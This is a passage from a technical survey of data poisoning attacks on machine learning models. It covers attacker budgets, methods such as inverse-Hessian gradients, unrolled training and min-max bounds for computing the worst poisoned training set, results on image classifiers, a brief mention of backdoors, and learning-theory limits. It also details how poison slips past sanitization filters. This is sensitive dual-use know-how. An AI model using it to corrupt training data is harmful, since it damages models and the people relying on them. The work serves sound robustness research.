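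An attacker who may shift every sensor reading by at most 0.02 can move the mean by up to 0.020, almost as far as by adding five readings of 1.0. If the same limit applies to only five readings, the attacker can move the mean by up to 0.001. A distance limit is therefore hard to interpret without the number of points it applies to.

A reading is a single number, so there is only one natural way to measure how far it moves. An MNIST digit image has 784 pixels, and the distance it moves depends on the norm used. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel, while the $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Neither measures what a person would notice. *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (Grazzi, Pontil and Salzo, 2023) allows an attacker to alter 9,000 of 45,000 MNIST images, each by an $L_2$ distance of at most 5. If pixel values run from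 0 to 1, the attacker can turn 25 pixels from black to white or shift all 784 by about 0.18. An $L_\infty$ limit of 0.18 would permit only the second change. For images of $d$ pixels, an $L_\infty$ limit of $r$ permits an $L_2$ distance of up to $r\sqrt d$, which is $28r$ in MNIST, so a radius can't be interpreted without knowing the norm.

Grazzi and colleagues draw the 9,000 images at random, so their attacker chooses only how to alter them. This attacker is weaker in that respect than the one in Sosnin and colleagues, who also chooses which examples to alter.

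The budget also has to suit the method of solution. Sosnin and colleagues write the attack, the training and the final test as one optimization problem and give each training point a switch $s_i$, equal to 1 if the attacker changes it and 0 otherwise. The budget becomes

$$\sum_i s_i\le k,\qquad x_i-r s_i\le x_i'\le x_i+r s_i.$$

The $L_\infty$ norm suits this scheme because it puts a separate upper and lower limit on each feature. They assume that a poisoned point takes the original's place in the training order, so their attackers can change or replace points but cannot enlarge the dataset.

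With this formulation, a solver can find the worst attack within the budget and prove that no other does more damage, which makes the certificate exact. So far it works only for very small problems. Sosnin and colleagues let the attacker replace 8 of 80 iris flower records, or change the outcomes of 50 of 320 diabetes patients by up to 0.5. On an artificial dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst label-flipping attack only when the budget was five flips or fewer. For larger budgets it still produced a valid upper limit on the damage.

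### A total for the whole dataset

A distance limit can also apply to the sum of all changes:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert_2^2\le c.$$

When the limit is on the total change, the attacker can change a few points a lot or many points a little. The better choice depends on whether the total sums squared or absolute changes, as it does for the ice record of Lake Mendota.

Under a limit on the sum of squared changes, the attacker can move the mean further by spreading the changes over many readings. Replacing five 0.4s with 1.0 changes each by 0.6, which gives a sum of squared changes of 1.8 and moves the mean by 0.030. With the same sum, the attacker could instead raise all hundred readings by 0.134 and move the mean by 0.134. Under a limit on the sum of absolute changes, which is 3.0 for the five replacements, spreading gains nothing, because the mean moves by 0.030 however the attacker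 divides the total.

*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* limits the attacker's squared changes to regression data to a total of $c=100$, which is between 1 and 5% of the sum of the squared outcomes. The paper describes this as a small perturbation, 3% of the outcomes' magnitude. But the budget limits squares, so 3% allows a change whose length is $\sqrt{0.03}$, or 17%, of the length of the outcome vector. With 100 training points, the attack roughly doubled the validation error, from 8.48 to between 16.0 and 17.0, while the best of 2,000 random changes within the same budget raised it to 11.3. The paper's method improves the attack in small steps by following gradients, which suits a squared total better than a count of changed points, because a count can only change in whole numbers.

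Limits on the total change and limits on the change to each point can allow very different amounts of change. Levine and Feizi describe a defence by Weber and colleagues whose guarantees cover a total $L_2$ change of at most 2 across all the pixels of 13,007 digit images. Grazzi and colleagues' attacker can move 9,000 images by 5 each, which is a total of $5\sqrt{9000}$, or about 474, if they measure pixels on the same scale.

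### Permitted sets and clean labels

As the sensor example showed, a count alone does not protect a mean. Theorists therefore often combine it with a permitted set $F$ that every added point must belong to:

$$B(D)=\{D\cup P:\ \lvert P\rvert\le\varepsilon n,\ P\subseteq F\}.$$

The set may come from a physical limit, such as a sensor's range, or from a filter that the learner runs before training. If the sensors' owner accepts only readings between 0.3 and 0.7, the attacker does best by adding five readings of 0.7, which moves the mean by 0.010 instead of 0.024.

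Steinhardt and colleagues study two filters for data with two classes. Let $\mu_y$ be the average point of class $y$ and $\mu_{-y}$ that of the other class. The sphere filter accepts points close to the centre of their class, and the slab filter looks only at their position along the line between the two centres:

$$\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert_2\le r_y,\qquad \lvert\langle x-\mu_y,\ \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle\rvert\le s_y.$$

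The learner sets the thresholds $r_y$ and $s_y$, for example so that the filter discards 30% of the data.

How much a filter helps depends on the data. Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an idealised learner that is given the true class centres. On images of the digits 1 and 7, none of their attacks pushed the error above 4%, even with 30% added poison. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews have many features that are irrelevant to the verdict, which leaves the attacker more room inside the permitted set.

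A real learner must estimate the centres from data that already contains the poison, so the attacker can shift the centres, and the permitted set with them. With 30% added poison, the error on the digits rose to 40%. The budget now includes the condition $P\subseteq F(D\cup P)$, so the poison partly determines which points are permitted.

In a clean-label attack, a poisoned example must also look as if its label is right. This restriction applies when the attacker has no say over the labels, like a spammer whose messages the owner correctly marks as spam. It also applies when the attacker fears an inspector, who would spot a picture of a dog labelled "cat" but not a slightly altered picture of a cat. *SAGE* (2026) considers three attacks of the second kind on image classifiers. "Feature collision" alters images until the model's internal representation of them nearly matches its representation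 of the target. "Bullseye polytope" surrounds the target's representation with those of several altered images. "Gradient matching" alters images so that training on them moves the model's parameters toward giving the attacker's wrong answer.

The usual formula for a clean-label attack, $\nu=0$, prevents the attacker from changing labels but doesn't guarantee that the labels are correct. Sosnin and colleagues count a replacement that preserves the label as clean-label, but an attacker with that budget could replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog and keep the label "cat". Adding a small limit on the distance between the original and its replacement rules this out in most cases, although only a person, or a model standing in for one, can judge whether the label still fits.

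Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, try to cover all such limits with a single condition, $S(P,D)\ge\tau$, which requires the poison to be similar enough to the clean data. $S$ may stand for a small number of points, small changes or similar distributions. These allow very different attacks, so the condition sets a specific limit only after someone chooses $S$.

### Corrupt participants

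In federated learning, the natural unit is the participant, since an attacker who controls a device controls all the data on it. If $M$ participants hold the datasets $D_1,\dots,D_M$ and the attacker controls at most $m$ of them, the budget set contains every

$$D_1'\cup\dots\cup D_M'\quad\text{with}\quad D_j'\ne D_j\ \text{for at most } m \text{ participants}.$$

Wang and Luan warn that even one compromised participant can bias the shared model. The size of the bias depends on the data that participant holds. Suppose 20 phones have five sensor readings each, and the server averages all hundred. A corrupt phone whose readings were all 0.4 can change them to 1.0 and move the mean by 0.030, the same as an attacker who replaces five individual readings. If one phone instead held fifty of the hundred readings, all 0.4, it could move the mean by 0.300. The server could give every phone equal weight,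 but then a phone with one reading would count as much as a phone with fifty, and an attacker who can easily register new phones would gain influence.

A participant who falsifies its data and then trains honestly is also weaker than one who falsifies the result. Suppose each phone sends only the mean of its readings, and no reading can exceed 1.0. A phone with false readings can send at most 1.0, while a phone that falsifies the mean itself can send 1,000 unless the server checks. Wang and Luan call both attacks poisoning, but a budget on training data covers only the first. Covering the second requires a limit on the messages.

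### What the budgets leave out

None of these formulas accounts for how difficult or expensive each change is to make. An attacker can cheaply gain control of thousands of web images by buying expired domain names, whereas changing one record in a hospital's database might require breaking in or bribing someone. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) argues that the number of poisoned samples is a poor measure of effort when an attacker can easily keep adding more. It proposes to limit how long before training the attack began ("earliness") or how long it lasted ("duration"), since nobody can go back and poison data that the learner collected earlier. This works for a log with reliable dates, but less well for web data, where the buyer of an expired domain can change what an old address delivers.

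The size of an attack's budget is also a poor guide to how easily the attack can be detected. Five readings of 1.0 stand out in a log that otherwise contains only 0.4 and 0.6. Shifting every reading by 0.02 does nearly as much damage, but an owner might well mistake it for a calibration error, even though it changes twenty times as many points.

The number of poisoned points also does not show how much their effect depends on combining them. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) proves that for support vector machines and logistic regression with two classes, an attacker needs only two distinct points, repeated as often as necessary, if the permitted set for each class is convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members. The sphere and slab filters both satisfy this condition. The formula $\lvert P\rvert\le 1000$ does not distinguish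 a thousand poisoned points that are copies of two, which a search for duplicates would find, from a thousand different points that do damage only in combination.

The table lists the budgets with sizes that researchers have used. The sizes come from different datasets and are not equivalent.

| Budget | Formula | Setting | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added points | $\lvert P\rvert\le\varepsilon n$ | Emails, reviews, uploads | 1 to 3%, sometimes 30% of the clean data |
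| Deleted points | $\lvert R\rvert\le\varepsilon n$ | Withdrawn or suppressed records | 9 to 500 insertions or deletions, in guarantees |
| Replaced points | $\lvert P\rvert=\lvert R\rvert\le k$ | Write access to stored data | 1 to 5 rows of a table; 8 of 80 records |
| Changed labels | $\lVert y'-y\rVert_0\le k$ | Outside annotators | 3 to 10% of labels |
| Distance per point | $\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert\le r$ for at most $k$ points | Subtle changes to images or measurements | 9,000 of 45,000 images, each by an $L_2$ distance of 5 |
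| Total change | $\sum_i\lVert x_i'-x_i\rVert_2^2\le c$ | Recorded outcomes | 1 to 5% of the sum of squared outcomes |
| Permitted set | $P\subseteq F$, with a limit on $\lvert P\rvert$ | Sensor ranges, outlier filters | 3 to 30% added, with a filter that discards 30% |
| Clean label | $y_i'=y_i$, with a small $r$ | Labels set by the learner; human inspection | About 1% of the training set in targeted attacks |
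| Corrupt participants | $D_j'\ne D_j$ for at most $m$ of $M$ | Federated learning | One participant or more |

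## Computing the worst training set within a budget

Even with a small budget, an attacker has too many options to try them all. There are about $10^{85}$ ways to flip 50 labels among the spam filter's thousand emails, and testing each one would require retraining the filter. Attackers therefore use methods that avoid checking most of these combinations. These methods often find a damaging training set, but they rarely guarantee that no worse one exists.

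### Why the search is hard

Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who can change only training labels and wants the wrong answer on one chosen input. They look for the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and also gives the attacker's answer. They prove that this problem is NP-complete. A proposed attack is quick to check, but an efficient method for finding the smallest one would also solve a large class of problems that have no known efficient solution.

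The proof starts from one of those problems, vertex cover. Given some dots joined by lines, the task is to pick as few dots as possible so that every line touches at least one picked dot. A triangle needs two. Gupta and colleagues turn each dot into a training example labelled −1, with a single feature of its own. Each line becomes an example labelled +1, with the features of its two dots plus one extra feature that all lines share. The chosen input has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants the classifier to label it −1.

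Suppose the classifier adds up one weight per feature and outputs the sign of the total. For it to label the chosen input −1, the extra feature's weight must be negative. A line then keeps its label of +1 only if at least one of its dots has a positive weight. The classifier also labels that dot's own example +1, so the attacker has to flip that example's label. Flipping the line's label instead never reduces the number of flips. The smallest attack therefore flips the labels of exactly the dots in a smallest vertex cover, which for the triangle means two labels.

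The published proof also covers classifiers that add a constant to the total, but the construction fails for them. A classifier that outputs +1 whenever an example has at least two features fits all six examples of the triangle and labels the chosen input −1 without any flips. The conclusion still holds, because the size of the smallest attack for one of the two possible answers, whichever is lower, equals the fewest training errors that any linear classifier can make. Finding this number is known to be NP-hard.

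This attacker doesn't know how the learner trains and only needs a suitable classifier to exist, so choosing the labels is hard even without the inner optimization. Training can add difficulties of its own. Mehra and Hamm (2019), in *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization*, point out that two-level problems can be NP-hard even when the outer objective is linear and the inner one quadratic. If several models fit the training data equally well, a tiny change in the poison can also make the attacker's score jump. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* adds that even when the score is smooth, finding a point where its slope is zero can be intractable.

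But NP-hardness describes the hardest cases, and a particular dataset may be easy to attack. In one dataset of handwritten digits, Gupta and colleagues found a 0 that a linear classifier could read as a 4 after they changed two of the thousands of labels. On small datasets, an integer-programming solver can find the smallest attack exactly. For larger ones, the researchers split the data into parts, find the fewest label changes needed for each part and add up the results. The sum never exceeds the true minimum, because the label changes in any successful attack on the whole dataset include a successful attack on each part.

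### How the model moves when one point moves

Instead of searching through whole datasets, an attacker can start with some poison and improve it gradually. This requires knowing how the trained parameters $\theta'$ respond when one poisoned point $z$ moves slightly. If the learner has found a minimum of its training loss $L$, the slope there is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta'(z);z)=0.$$

After $z$ moves and the learner retrains, the slope is zero again. The slope's total change must therefore also be zero, which gives

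$$H\,\frac{d\theta'}{dz}+\nabla^2_{\theta z}L=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta'}{dz}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta z}L.$$

The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters, and it measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The term $\nabla^2_{\theta z}L$ measures how moving the training point changes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this change into a shift in the trained parameters, which is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat and small where it curves sharply. Multiplying the result by the gradient of $J$ gives the direction in which the attacker moves the point.

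For the 105 sensor readings, the loss is the sum of $(\theta-x_i)^2$, so $H=210$ and the derivative of the loss gradient with respect to one reading is −2. The formula gives $2/210 = 1/105$, which is correct because increasing one of 105 readings raises their mean by $1/105$ of the increase.

With less simple learners, following the gradient may not lead to the best attack. Suppose a learner fits a line through the origin by least squares. The clean data give it a slope of 1, and their squared inputs add up to 10. The attacker wants the lowest possible slope and can add one point with outcome −5 and any input $x$ between −10 and 10. Training then gives

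$$\theta'=\frac{10-5x}{10+x^2},\qquad \frac{d\theta'}{dx}=-\frac{2\theta' x+5}{10+x^2}.$$

At $x=0$ the derivative is −0.5, so the attacker moves the point to the right and stops near 5.7, where the slope is −0.44. At $x=-3$ the derivative is +0.15, so an attacker who starts there moves the point to the left and stops at the edge of the permitted range, where the slope is 0.55. Both attackers have lowered the slope and neither can lower it further with a small move, but the first has done far more damage.

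Biggio and colleagues used this kind of gradient in 2012 to move their single poisoned digit. The hinge loss of a support vector machine has a kink, so they differentiated the equations that hold at the optimum instead of using an ordinary Hessian. These equations stay the same only while the same training points determine the boundary, which limits how far one gradient is reliable. In 2015 Mei and Zhu extended the approach to a broad class of learners. They reduced the two levels to one by replacing the learner's problem with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker optimality conditions, which generalise "the slope is zero" to problems with constraints. They described the attacker's resulting problem as convex, which would have ruled out traps like the one at $x=-3$, but later told Steinhardt and colleagues that this claim was incorrect.

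A neural network's Hessian is too large to store. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian has more than $10^{14}$ entries. Attackers avoid storing it by solving $Hv=\nabla_\theta J$ for a single vector $v$, using a method that only needs products of $H$ with other vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient, and the same $v$ works for every poisoned point. In 2022, Lu and colleagues built an attack on neural networks this way. They alternated one step of improving the poison with 20 steps of training the model on it. A separate network produced all the poisoned images together, so a larger budget did not lengthen the computation.

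The formula also assumes that the learner reaches a minimum and that $H$ has an inverse there. Grazzi and colleagues show that the gradient exists if each training step is a contraction, meaning it brings any two parameter settings closer together. Gradient descent with small enough steps has this property when the loss is smooth and curves upward in every direction. A neural network's parameters can usually change in some directions without affecting the loss, in which case $H$ has no inverse. Mehra and Hamm avoid the inverse by adjusting the poison and the parameters together. They penalise any remaining slope in the training loss, and raise the penalty until the parameters are close to ones that training could return.

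### Differentiating the training run

An attacker can also differentiate the training run itself, one step at a time, which researchers call unrolling. If the learner uses gradient descent with step size $\eta$, then

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t;z),\qquad \frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dz}=(I-\eta H_t)\frac{d\theta_t}{dz}-\eta\nabla^2_{\theta z}L(\theta_t;z).$$

The derivative starts at zero because the initial parameters don't depend on the poison. Each training step then adds the poison's direct effect on that step to what remains of its earlier effects. Unrolling follows a training run that may stop anywhere, so it doesn't need a unique minimum, or any minimum. This suits neural networks, but a full run has thousands of steps, and the usual backward method of computing the derivative needs the parameters from every one. Attackers have therefore often unrolled only the last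 few steps.

Cutting the run short makes the gradient less accurate. If the sensors' owner finds the mean by gradient descent on half the average squared distance, with a step size of 0.1, the computed effect of one reading after $k$ steps is $(1-0.9^k)/105$, which is 19% of the true effect after two steps and 65% after ten. In a model with many parameters and step size $\eta$, the computed response in a direction where the loss has curvature $h$ is a fraction $1-(1-\eta h)^k$ of the full response. Short unrolling therefore underestimates the response most in the nearly flat directions, where the inverse-Hessian formula predicts the largest movements. The computed gradient is too small and may also point the wrong way.

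Tests by Lu and colleagues in 2022 show how these compromises limit attacks. An unrolled attack from 2017 had worked against models trained on a thousand digit images. On the full MNIST collection, it ran for 2,153 hours, about 90 days, and lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points. MetaPoison, which unrolls two steps and averages over 24 models at different stages of training, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.05 points. Lu and colleagues' own attack lowered it by 5.54 points, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because MetaPoison was designed for targeted attacks.

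*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) made it practical to differentiate through the whole of training. Its method saves the model's state at a few steps and reruns parts of the training to recover the rest. For a run of 10,000 steps, it can keep about 40 states in memory instead of 10,000, using about as much computation as five training runs. The resulting gradients are exact, but for standard training they were mostly useless and often infinite. A tiny change in the data can send the training down a different path, so the slope at one point is of little use for predicting what happens a short distance away.

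Engstrom and colleagues therefore changed the training as well. They varied the network's width, the size of its output and the position of its normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. They kept a combination for which small changes in the data had steadier effects on the finished model. This reduced accuracy only slightly and made the gradients useful.

Even an exact gradient applies only to one training run, with a fixed random start and a fixed order of examples. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) shows that the order alone can matter. Choosing which 75 MNIST examples a model saw first lowered its accuracy after one pass through the data from 92.96% to 91.95%, with every image and label unchanged. The effect was small, and the model kept improving. But contrary to the classical model's assumption, a training set alone does not determine a network's parameters, so an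 attacker who can't predict the order has to find poison that works across many runs.

Unrolling is routine for smaller models. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) uses it to poison regression models by replacing some of the training samples.

### From test loss to a min-max problem

Gradient methods produce an attack without showing how much worse another attack could be. The min-max ceiling of Steinhardt and colleagues does limit this, and computing it also produces an attack. Let $P$ be the $\varepsilon n$ added points, $\hat\theta$ the parameters learned after the filter has discarded everything outside its permitted set $F$, and $L(\theta;S)$ the total loss on a dataset $S$. Three steps then lead from the expected loss on new examples to the min-max problem:

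$$\max_P \mathbb{E}\,\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)\ \approx\ \max_P\tfrac1n L(\hat\theta;D)\ \le\ \max_P\tfrac1n L\big(\hat\theta;D\cup(P\cap F)\big)\ \approx\ \max_{P\subseteq F}\,\min_\theta\,\tfrac1n L(\theta;D\cup P).$$

The first and last steps rest on the two earlier assumptions, that the clean training loss is close to the loss on new data and that the filter removes little that matters. Steinhardt and colleagues justify the first assumption by limiting the size of the parameters, so that the difference between the two losses shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Only the middle step, which adds the loss on the surviving poison, is a true inequality. We call the result $M$.

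Computing $M$ still means choosing a whole poisoned dataset. Swapping the order of moves, so that the attacker sees the model first, gives an upper bound:

$$M\ \le\ \min_\theta U(\theta),\qquad U(\theta)=\tfrac1n L(\theta;D)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

$U$ contains only one poisoned point because the model is now fixed. The loss on the poison is a sum with one term per point, and no term affects the others, so the attacker can maximize it with $\varepsilon n$ copies of the permitted point that has the highest loss. The search is therefore for a single point instead of a whole dataset. Any $\theta$ gives a valid upper bound on $M$. If the loss is convex, so is $U$, which makes the lowest bound easy to approach.

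The algorithm plays the game one point at a time:

1. Find the permitted point on which the current model has the highest loss, and add it to the poison.
2. Compute $U$ for the current model, and keep the lowest value so far, $U^*$.
3. Move the parameters a small step to reduce the loss on the clean data plus $\varepsilon$ times the loss on the new point.
4. Repeat until the poison contains $\varepsilon n$ points, then train a model on the clean data and the poison together.

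The average loss of this last model, in which the total is again divided by $n$, cannot exceed $M$, because $M$ is the most that any poison achieves. The true value of $M$ therefore lies between this loss and $U^*$. The distance between them depends on the regret of the steps, which is their total loss over all rounds minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight:

$$U^*-\tfrac1n\min_\theta L(\theta;D\cup P)\ \le\ \frac{\text{Regret}(\varepsilon n)}{\varepsilon n}.$$

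With suitable steps, the right-hand side shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon n}$, so quadrupling the number of poisoned points halves the guaranteed distance. When the dataset is large, any other attack on $M$ can be only slightly better.

A simple version of the algorithm, run on the sensor readings, starts from an estimate of 0.5, for which readings of 0 and 1 are equally bad, and adds a 1. This moves the estimate slightly above 0.5, so the worst reading is now 0, and adding a 0 pulls the estimate back below 0.5. After five rounds the poison consists of three 1s and two 0s, the best set for the min-max problem, and the attack achieves 2.248, just under the bound of 2.250. But this mixed poison barely moves the mean. A small gap proves that an attack is nearly the best for $M$, but it may not be the best for the attacker's real aim.

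### What the bound showed in 2017

Steinhardt and colleagues found that with the ideal filter and 30% poison, a support vector machine's error stayed at or below 4%, both on the digits 1 and 7 and on 1,800 images of dogs and fish. Their upper bounds were 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals. These bounds limit the average hinge loss, and because each mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, they also limit the share of mistakes.

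On these images, the loss on the clean data came close to the upper bound because the model could fit the poisoned data almost perfectly and the intermediate inequality was nearly tight. Most of the poisoned data for the digits lay very near a single point on the boundary of the permitted set. Optimizing the poisoned data by gradient steps did less damage, apparently because that method stopped at local optima.

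On the film reviews, where 3% poison had nearly doubled the error to 23%, each poisoned review had to contain every word a whole number of times. With 89,527 different words in the collection, finding the worst possible review exactly was too hard. Steinhardt and colleagues computed the bound without this restriction and built the attack using random rounding, which left a wide gap between the bound and the attack's measured effect. The measured 23% is therefore only a lower limit on the error an attacker could cause.

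When the filter had to estimate the class centres from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error to 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish. The attack on the digits put nearly all its points in one place, which shifted the estimated centre of their class and turned the filter's boundaries until it accepted those points. The argument for a single worst point also fails here, because each point affects which others the filter accepts. The bound still held, but there was no guarantee that an attack could come close to it. With up to 5% poison, it guaranteed an average loss of at most 0.12 on the digits.

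Random label errors do far less harm than computed poison. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) gave wrong labels to randomly chosen images in training sets of 8,000. On MNIST, changing 5% of the labels lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.4 points, and changing 20% lowered it by 7.1. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, never lost more than 0.8 points. On pictures of clothing, a linear support vector machine lost 6.6 points with 10% of the labels changed and 6.0 with 20%. The smaller loss at 20% is probably noise, since the experiment used only 2,000 test images and one random seed.

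The 2017 bound does not extend to neural networks. Their losses are not convex, so an attacker might steer training into a bad local minimum that the calculation does not cover. The min-max attack also transfers poorly to them. In a 2022 test by Lu and colleagues on MNIST with 3% poison, it lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.55 points but did not harm either of two neural networks.

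### Are deep networks hard to poison?

For several years, indiscriminate attacks on deep networks did little damage for their budget. In the 2022 tests, the strongest attack added 3% poison and lowered the accuracy of neural networks by 1.1 to 5.5 points. Even when Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones, two networks for reading digits lost 0.1 points or less.

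These results could mean that networks resist poison or that the attacks were weak. A result in the 2022 paper suggests that weak attacks are at least part of the explanation. Lu and colleagues computed poison for logistic regression that lowered its accuracy by 2.79 points, but the same amount of poison computed for a convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 points. The attack on logistic regression had therefore missed the worst training set, even though logistic regression's training problem is convex.

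A year later the same researchers came back to the question. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, first pick bad parameters $\theta^*$ by altering a trained model directly, and then look for poison that would make training stop there. If $g_D$ is the average gradient of the loss on the clean data at $\theta^*$ and $g_P$ the average on the poison, the two must cancel:

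$$g_D+\varepsilon\, g_P=0.$$

The attacker can adjust the poison towards this condition without retraining the model at every step. The condition also shows how much poison a given $\theta^*$ requires. In logistic regression with two classes, a poisoned example contributes at least −0.278 to the gradient along the direction of $\theta^*$, however extreme its features are. The attacker therefore needs

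$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \frac{\langle\theta^*,g_D\rangle}{0.278}.$$

If the clean gradient along that direction is 0.05, an attacker needs poison amounting to at least 18% of the clean data to produce $\theta^*$. Squared loss imposes no such minimum, because a point far enough away can contribute a gradient of any size, as with the single sensor reading of 1,000.

For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the estimated threshold for reaching one chosen $\theta^*$ exactly was 129% of the clean data. But an attacker can do a lot of damage without reaching $\theta^*$. The model with those parameters was 21.7 points less accurate than the clean model, and 3% poison already lowered accuracy by 13.7 points.

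Engstrom and colleagues credit the best earlier attack to the same 2023 paper but report a much smaller effect, a drop in CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92% to 91%. Much of the difference may arise because Lu and colleagues, in their main results, let the poisoned images have pixel values outside the range of the clean ones. When they kept pixel values within that range on MNIST, the damage from 3% poison fell from 9.6 to 5.9 points for a convolutional network and from 22.8 to 11.3 for logistic regression. The two papers also used different networks, which may explain some of the difference.

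Engstrom and colleagues computed gradients through all of training and used them to alter 1,000 of 40,000 training images, which lowered accuracy on new images from 92% to 78%. They had adapted the training to suit their method, which an attacker normally cannot do, so accuracy might fall less for a learner with other settings.

| Attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier | Poison rate | Accuracy before and after |
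|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels, tested by Lu and colleagues in 2022 | 3% of the clean data | 95.0% → 94.8% |
| MetaPoison, two unrolled steps, same tests | 3% of the clean data | 95.0% → 92.9% |
| Inverse-Hessian gradients, same tests | 3% of the clean data | 95.0% → 89.4% |
| Cancelled gradients, Lu and colleagues in 2023 | 3% of the clean data, pixel range not enforced | 95.0% → 81.2% |
| Gradients through all of training, Engstrom and colleagues | 2.5% of the training set | 92% → 78% |

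Deep networks are thus easier to poison than the 2022 tests suggested, and much of their apparent resistance came from weak optimization. None of these attacks is proven to be the worst within its budget, so stronger ones may exist.

Indiscriminate attacks still need much more poison than attacks with narrower aims. Carlini and colleagues needed to poison only 0.00025% of a dataset to change a model's output for one image. In Khan and Abusaqer's tests of simpler classifiers, backdoors in 5% of the training images worked on at least 96.7% of the test images with the trigger and lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 0.7 percentage points.

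The strong results also depend on detailed knowledge of the learner. When Lu and colleagues designed poisoned data using a logistic regression model in 2022 and used it against a convolutional network, the damage fell from 1.11 points to 0.27. They also found that two older attacks became less effective on larger training sets, even with the poison rate fixed at 3%. The largest dataset in their later experiments has 100,000 images, about 1/4,000 the size of LAION-400M.

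## The lowest error any learner can reach

If an attack makes two different ground truths produce the same training data, no learning procedure can tell them apart. Learning theorists have worked out how much error this makes unavoidable, and closed several long-standing gaps in these results in 2025 and 2026.

The theory assumes that a fixed rule gives every input its correct label, +1 or −1. The learner doesn't know this rule but knows a class that contains it, such as all linear classifiers. New inputs arrive at random from some distribution, and a predictor's error is the chance that it mislabels the next one.

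A class of rules is harder to learn when its rules can label inputs in more ways. The VC dimension $d$, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in all $2^d$ possible ways. Rules of the form "spam if the score exceeds $t$" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give one message either label but cannot mark the lower-scoring of two messages as spam and the higher-scoring one as legitimate. Linear classifiers with $m$ features and an added constant have a VC dimension of $m+1$. From $n$ clean examples, a suitable learner reaches an expected error of at most $d/(n+1)$, so without an attacker, the owner can make the expected error as small as they like by collecting enough data.

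### Malicious, nasty and label noise

In the malicious noise model, which Valiant introduced in 1985, the attacker controls each training example independently with probability $\varepsilon$. The attacker can replace those examples with anything but cannot choose which ones it controls. Under nasty noise, which Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz introduced in 2002, the attacker sees the whole clean sample, then chooses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples and changes them however it likes. Under label noise, the attacker also chooses the examples but can change only their labels. In all three models, $\varepsilon$ is a fraction of the whole training set.

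The limits below exist because an attacker decides where to place the errors in the training data. If each label were instead reversed at random with a fixed probability below one half, the true rule would still disagree with fewer labels on average than any other rule, as *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* explains. A learner with enough data could therefore find the true rule.

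### Two truths behind the same data

Suppose one newsletter makes up 20% of a company's mail. Two rules differ only on this newsletter, which one classifies as spam and the other as legitimate. The training set has 1,000 emails, including 200 copies of the newsletter. The attacker can change 10% of the set and reverses the labels on 100 of those copies, picked at random. The learner then sees 100 newsletters marked as spam and 100 marked as legitimate, whichever rule is true.

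No method can tell the two cases apart, even with more data of the same kind. A deterministic predictor always gives the same input the same answer, so under one of the two rules it mislabels every copy of the newsletter, which is 20% of the mail. In general, an attacker who controls a share $\varepsilon$ of the data can do this to an input that makes up $2\varepsilon$ of it, which forces an error of $2\varepsilon$. Because the attacker changed only labels, the limit holds for label noise as well as for nasty noise.

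Under malicious noise the attacker can't touch the clean examples and has to outnumber them instead. Of 1,000 training examples, about 900 are clean. If 100 of those are newsletters, the attacker turns all 100 poisoned examples into newsletters with the opposite label, and the learner again sees an even split. For this to work, the newsletter's share $p$ of the clean mail must satisfy $(1-\varepsilon)p=\varepsilon$, so the forced error is

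$$p=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

or 11.1% at $\varepsilon=10\%$. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* calls this kind of proof the method of induced distributions.

With enough data, a learner can match both limits by choosing the rule that makes the fewest training errors. The true rule is right on every example that the attacker left alone, so it makes at most $\varepsilon n$ errors, and the chosen rule makes no more than that. Under malicious noise, all of these errors might fall on the $(1-\varepsilon)n$ clean examples, for an error rate of $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$. Under nasty noise, the chosen rule might also be wrong on the $\varepsilon n$ originals that the attacker overwrote, which brings its error rate on the original sample to $2\varepsilon$. If the sample is large compared with the VC dimension, the error rate on new inputs is nearly the same.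 The limits don't account for computing time, and finding the rule with the fewest training errors is NP-hard for linear classifiers.

### What randomness buys

A predictor that tosses a coin for each newsletter is wrong on half of them under either rule. A predictor that always gives the same answer is wrong on all of them under one rule and none under the other. Both have the same error averaged over the two rules, but the coin lowers the worst-case error from 20% to 10% under nasty noise and from 11.1% to 5.6% under malicious noise. The worst case matters because an attacker would arrange it.

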